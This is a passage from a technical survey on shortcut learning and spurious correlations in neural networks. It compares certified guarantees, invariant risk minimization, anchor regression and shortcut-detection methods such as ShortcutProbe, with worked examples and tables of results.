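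Comparing the two prompts can also mislead, because language models react even to rewording that leaves the meaning the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises such tests for attributing every difference in the output to the changed attribute, and uses paraphrases as a baseline instead. If paraphrases change the answers just as often, the difference between the answers about a man and a woman may have little to do with gender.

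*COFT* (2026) tries to reduce the bias itself by constraining the text while the model generates it. It reports 20–40% less bias than the strongest competing method on two models, but this measured improvement does not provide a lower bound on the probability of an unbiased answer.

### Certification or careful testing

Whether such results count as certificates is debatable. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, contrasts certification, which computes a theoretical guarantee, with searching for failures, which proves nothing if it finds none. By this standard, a lower bound on group accuracy is a certificate, because it follows from a theorem and covers untested images. The bound relies on sampling and a confidence level, but so does randomized smoothing, whose results researchers readily call certificates.

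The argument against the name is that a test score with an error bar is ordinary statistics. The calculation uses no information about the network beyond its test results, and it doesn't show that any particular image is safe.

Unlike a group floor, a smoothed classifier draws its own noise, so the samples come from the right distribution by design. The theorem therefore covers every image in the ball, including one an attacker picked. A group floor depends on new images coming from the same groups as the test images, which the operator can't enforce. Chaudhary and colleagues control how they draw their prefixes but not what users type. These guarantees are real, but their weakest part is an assumption about future inputs that more test data from the same source can't check.

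A proof over inputs would replace part of that assumption. For example, *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, certifies language models against changes to a given prompt, such as replacing words with synonyms. Such a certificate covers rare substitutions as well as common ones.

Proofs over inputs can also be combined with group floors. Suppose a verifier certifies 55% of the waterbirds on land against a range of brightness changes, and a larger share of every other group. Accuracy is then at least 55% for every mix of the groups, even if someone also changes the brightness of each new image within that range. With 1,000 test images per group, the floor at 95% confidence is about 51%. This part of the guarantee needs no Hellinger distance because it covers every brightness change within the range.

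The gain would be greatest for groups without data. With certificates that cover a change of background, an operator could guarantee accuracy for waterbirds on land without having any photographs of them, provided the birds look the same on land as on water.

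## Whether the shortcut can be identified before it causes a failure

Most guarantees that help against shortcuts require someone to specify which features are spurious, using a mask on each image, a generator that varies those features, or group labels that name them. Guarantees based on a distance between distributions don't need this information, but ranking networks by them can place one that uses the background above one that doesn't. A program that found the spurious features before the correlation broke would remove the need for human judgement.

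### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a training set contains only waterbirds on water, labeled 1, and landbirds on land, labeled 0. The label could stand for either the kind of bird or the habitat. The training set would be exactly the same in both cases, however large it is.

The correct label for a picture of a waterbird in a forest is 1 in the bird world and 0 in the habitat world. A training method receives the same data in both worlds, so its model predicts 1 with the same probability q in both. Its accuracy on such pictures is therefore q in the bird world and 1 − q in the habitat world. At least one of these is at most 50%, so no method can beat random guessing in both worlds.

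The same holds for certificates. If a verifier certifies that 1 is the correct label for the forest picture, the certificate is false in the habitat world. Without more information, a sound verifier therefore cannot issue this certificate in either world. A mask over the background would be enough, but the proof would then depend on the mask being right.

Training images in which the shortcut doesn't match the label can help identify it if the labels are reliable. In Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time, so a program could pick out the bird as the core feature because it has no exceptions. This fails when labels contain errors, because the core feature then has exceptions too. Suppose an object's shape matches the label in 75% of images and its colour in 85%. Colour is then the better predictor, but the percentages can't show whether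 it is spurious, as it could be when classifying digits, or core, as it could be when identifying ripe tomatoes.

### Equally accurate networks with different shortcuts

The bird example is a case of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A network that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds both score 100% on the data above, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

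D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified problems from structural failures, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a network that ignores them loses accuracy on the training distribution. In an underspecified problem, a network can ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy on that distribution, but the training objective doesn't favour doing so.

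D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do well on pixelated ones.

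Seeds also affected how much models relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The judgments of all 100 models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men, and how well these associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others that were about equally accurate.

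A guarantee applies only to the particular network that someone tested or verified. A company that retrains its model has to measure the group accuracies again, even if the average accuracy stays the same.

### Using several environments

A shortcut can be distinguished from a reliable feature if the data come from several sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cows, which appear on green pastures in perhaps 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but their shape is linked to them equally in both. Researchers usually shuffle data from all sources together before training, which destroys this information.

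A small regression problem shows how the comparison works. The aim is to predict Y from X₁, which is a cause of Y, and X₂, which is an effect of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The two training environments differ only in σ². The table gives the coefficients of the best linear prediction in each.

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
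|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. It also keeps working if a new environment sets X₂ to an arbitrary value, whereas predictors that use X₂ can fail badly. Minimising the higher of the two environments' losses would not find the X₁ predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the two losses, and minimising any such average favours predictors that use X₂.

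Invariant risk minimization (IRM) extends the idea to neural networks. A network Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w makes the prediction from them. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

This is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version turns the condition into a penalty:

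Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w at w = 1)²].

Φ produces the score, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a classifier if its confidence is wrong for any training environment, on Colored MNIST. The label in this dataset indicates whether a digit is below 5, but it is wrong in 25% of images. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. For a classifier that uses only colour, the correct log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39 in the first training environment and ln 9 = 2.20 in the second, so it always incurs a penalty. For a classifier that uses only the digit, they are ln 3 = 1.10 in both, so it can avoid the penalty.

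| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on digits without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% accuracy on average. IRM came fairly close to that limit even though nobody had specified that colour was spurious.

IRM assumes that core features are the stable ones. If ducks appeared on water equally often in every country, IRM would have no basis for rejecting the water. It can also reject a core feature. Suppose a sign of pneumonia appears on the X-rays of 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. At Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, a patient with the sign has an 82% chance of being sick, but at the NIH's prevalence of 1.2%, the chance is 10%. Because the relation between the sign and the label varies between hospitals, IRM penalises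 it. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this relation can vary when the label causes the input, as when a disease alters an X-ray.

### How many environments are enough

Even if the core features are stable, two environments may be too few to identify the shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label is +1 or −1 and shifts the average of every feature up or down. The size of the shift is the same in every environment for core features but varies for spurious ones. In a single environment, nothing distinguishes the two kinds of feature, and IRM reduces to ordinary training.

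Suppose two spurious features, a lake and a photographer's signature, each have noise of variance 1. For positive labels, their averages are 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other. How well each feature predicts the label differs between the environments, but their sum averages 3 in both, so it looks as stable as the bird's shape. Because using the sum also lowers the loss, IRM favors a model that uses it. If both correlations reverse in a new environment, the average becomes −3 and the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because its average there would have been 4.

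Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the observed data are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, its best solution always uses spurious features. A problem with 100 spurious features needs at least 101 environments. Colored MNIST has enough, with two environments and one spurious feature.

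The result for non-linear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on nearly all the training data and every feature elsewhere. It incurs almost no penalty, and telling it apart from the right predictor would take an exponentially large number of examples. In a new environment that differs enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong. The objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. Low loss and a low penalty in training therefore don't guarantee good performance in a new environment.

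The practical objective used for invariant risk minimization (IRM) can also fail even when the environments provide enough information to identify the invariant predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a case in which two environments are enough, but a version of IRM still accepts a predictor that isn't invariant.

### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

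Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give up the aim of protecting against every possible shift and obtain an exact guarantee for a limited family. Their method uses a variable A, called the anchor, which records where each training example came from, such as a hospital or an experimental batch. Let r = Y − X·b be the error of a linear prediction, and let r_A be the part of r that a linear function of A can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

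average of (r − r_A)² + γ × average of r_A².

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between sources.

In their main example, a hidden variable H affects both the input and the target:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67 because a high X is also evidence of a high H. In a new environment, a fixed shift t takes the place of A. The average squared error is then

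(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

| Method | Coefficient b | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| True causal effect | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient is completely stable, but it is best only for large shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity that anchor regression minimises equals the worst average squared error over a known set of shifts. In this example, the set contains all shifts of X up to √γ. With γ = 5, anchor regression's average squared error is at most 4.4 for every shift up to 2.24, and no other coefficient has a lower maximum.

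This is a certificate over distributions, and it suits spurious correlations better than the Hellinger bound does because the data determine the kinds of shift it covers. But it covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the training hospitals differ in image brightness but all use the same metal token, the guarantee covers larger changes in brightness but not a new token. The theorem also requires linear relations between the variables, so it cannot be applied directly to the pixels of photographs.

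### Combining causal features with randomized smoothing

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies IRM to certified image classifiers. Its method, GLEAN, trains an encoder on two environments with the IRM penalty, so that the encoder's output should contain only core features. Every layer of the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. GLEAN then applies randomized smoothing to the encoder's output rather than to the image.

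This gives a certified radius R around the encoder's output. Because the encoder can't increase distances, the prediction stays constant for every image within R of the original. This part of the guarantee holds for the classifier that adds noise to the encoder's output. But the theorem for input images defines a classifier that adds noise to the image, and the proof doesn't cover that classifier.

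Qiao and colleagues also claim that the guarantee carries over to new environments. Two images from different environments do get the same prediction and radius if they have the same encoder output, but this is true of any encoder. The theorem does not show that a digit gets the same output in red and in green. The proof assumes that the relation between the causal factors and the label is the same in every environment, and then treats the encoder's output as if it were those factors, a step that depends on IRM having worked.

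The certified ball is also too small to cover the shortcut. The main experiments use a noise level of 0.12, so the radius can't exceed 0.46. Changing just one fully bright pixel from red to green moves the image by 1.41.

The experiments reversed the spurious correlation at test time. The spurious feature was colour for classifying digits, blond hair for detecting smiles in CelebA, and drawing style for telling animals from vehicles in DomainNet. The table shows the certified accuracy (%) of GLEAN and of the best of four other smoothing methods at each radius.

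| Dataset | GLEAN, radius 0 | Best other | GLEAN, radius 0.25 | Best other | GLEAN, radius 0.45 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 64.3 | 27.2 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 38.6 | 10.3 |
| CelebA | 62.0 | 31.0 | 51.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 | 20.0 |
| DomainNet | 63.0 | 33.0 | 43.0 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 27.0 |

GLEAN clearly relied less on the spurious features than the other methods, none of which tries to remove them. Without the IRM penalty, its results were much worse, so most of the benefit comes from training on several environments.

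The certified figures are less impressive when compared with those of a trivial classifier. All three tasks have two equally common classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 50% at every radius up to the maximum. Its average certified radius, counting errors as zero, would be 0.229. GLEAN's average radius was 0.247 on Colored MNIST, 0.233 on CelebA and 0.209 on DomainNet.

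Qiao and colleagues also knew the spurious features in advance. They built the two training environments by varying how often each feature matched the label, for example 80% and 90% of the time for colour. In practice, someone would have to find data sources that happen to differ in how often the spurious features match the label.

### Finding shortcuts in a network's errors

Other methods look for shortcuts in a trained network. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from images of different classes that the network labels the same. If the network labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the images may share a feature, such as a lake, that led to this label.

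ShortcutProbe works in two stages:

1. It represents each held-out image by the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. It then searches for a small set of directions in this space such that the part of each list along those directions is enough to produce the network's answer. A second term keeps this part close to the full list.
2. It retrains the last layer by minimising λL/L_s, where L is the loss on the full lists and L_s is the loss on the parts along the suspected directions. The last layer thus learns to classify the images correctly while making those parts useless for predicting the label.

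The method needs class labels but no group labels. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with race and gender as spurious attributes. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method without group labels | ShortcutProbe |
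|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 76.6 | 79.9 |

These are large gains over ordinary training, though the lead over the best competing method is small on Waterbirds. It is less certain that the gains come from finding the shortcuts, because on CheXpert, Zheng and colleagues got some improvement even when they chose the directions at random. Searching for the directions helped further, and six directions worked best, which is also the number of combinations of race and gender in the data.

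The method also depends on which images are held out. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training images instead of held-out ones, accuracy hardly improved, because the network already classified most of them correctly. In the two-worlds example, a network could classify every held-out image correctly and still use the background, so there would be no errors to reveal the shortcut. The method works when the held-out data contain labelled exceptions, which distinguish the bird world from the habitat world.

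### When there is more than one shortcut

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two controlled spurious features, the background and a second object in the scene. Most earlier work had assumed a single shortcut.

A linear example shows how removing one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on another. Suppose a core feature, a background and a second object all measure the label with independent noise, whose variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.2. The best prediction weights them by inverse variance, which gives weights of 0.06, 0.63 and 0.31. If training removes the network's reliance on the background, the second object's weight rises to 0.83 and the core feature's only to 0.17. A certificate that the network ignores the background would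 then be correct, even though the network depends on the second object more than before.

*MiMu* (2025) found that adding watermarks that predicted the label made image classifiers rely less on backgrounds. Performance with both shortcuts present was usually between the results for each shortcut alone. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, lists how multiple shortcuts interact as an open problem and notes that this is harder to study when the shortcuts are unknown.

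*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares recent methods on UrbanCars. The table shows each method's accuracy on data like the training set, how many percentage points that accuracy drops when one or both spurious features conflict with the label, and worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Fall: background | Fall: object | Fall: both | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 20.0% |
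| SPARE, best setting | 98.0% | 7.3 | 6.1 | 45.4 | 32.3% |
| Sebra | 91.9% | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 88.5% |
| Peel, with a hand-made list | 97.3% | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 94.1% |

After ordinary training, either feature alone can compensate for the other, so testing them one at a time hides most of the problem. Sebra reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, which fits the Whac-A-Mole pattern, although the figure for the object has a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. ShortcutProbe and Peel greatly reduced both kinds of reliance. Reducing reliance on one shortcut therefore does not always increase reliance on another, at least when there are two and the data make both detectable.

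Peel also did well in a more direct test. Swapping only the background changed 1.0% of answers with Peel, compared with 5.6% with ShortcutProbe and 22.9% after ordinary training.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Each guarantee combines a theorem with an assumption about which features or populations matter.

| Guarantee | What the proof covers | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Masked perturbation set | every allowed change inside the mask | the mask contains all the spurious features and no core ones |
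| Transformation or generator | every image the formula or generator produces within the radius | these images include the real changes and keep their labels |
| Distance between distributions | every population within the radius | the new population is that close |
| Known groups | every mix of the groups, at the stated confidence | the groups capture the shortcut and don't change internally |
| Anchor regression | every shift in the stated family | relations are linear and new shifts follow known directions |
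| GLEAN | every image within a small ℓ2 ball | the encoder has separated core from spurious features |

Better verifiers can add to the middle column, but they can't establish the assumptions in the right column, because the same network and training data are compatible with both worlds described above.

Some of these assumptions are easy to test once someone suspects a particular feature. One correctly labelled picture of a waterbird in a forest is enough to determine whether the labels depend on the bird or the habitat. If a quarter of all labels are wrong, a majority vote over 15 pictures of waterbirds in forests still gives the right answer with a probability of 98%. Thinking to collect those pictures is harder when every waterbird in the training set appears on water.
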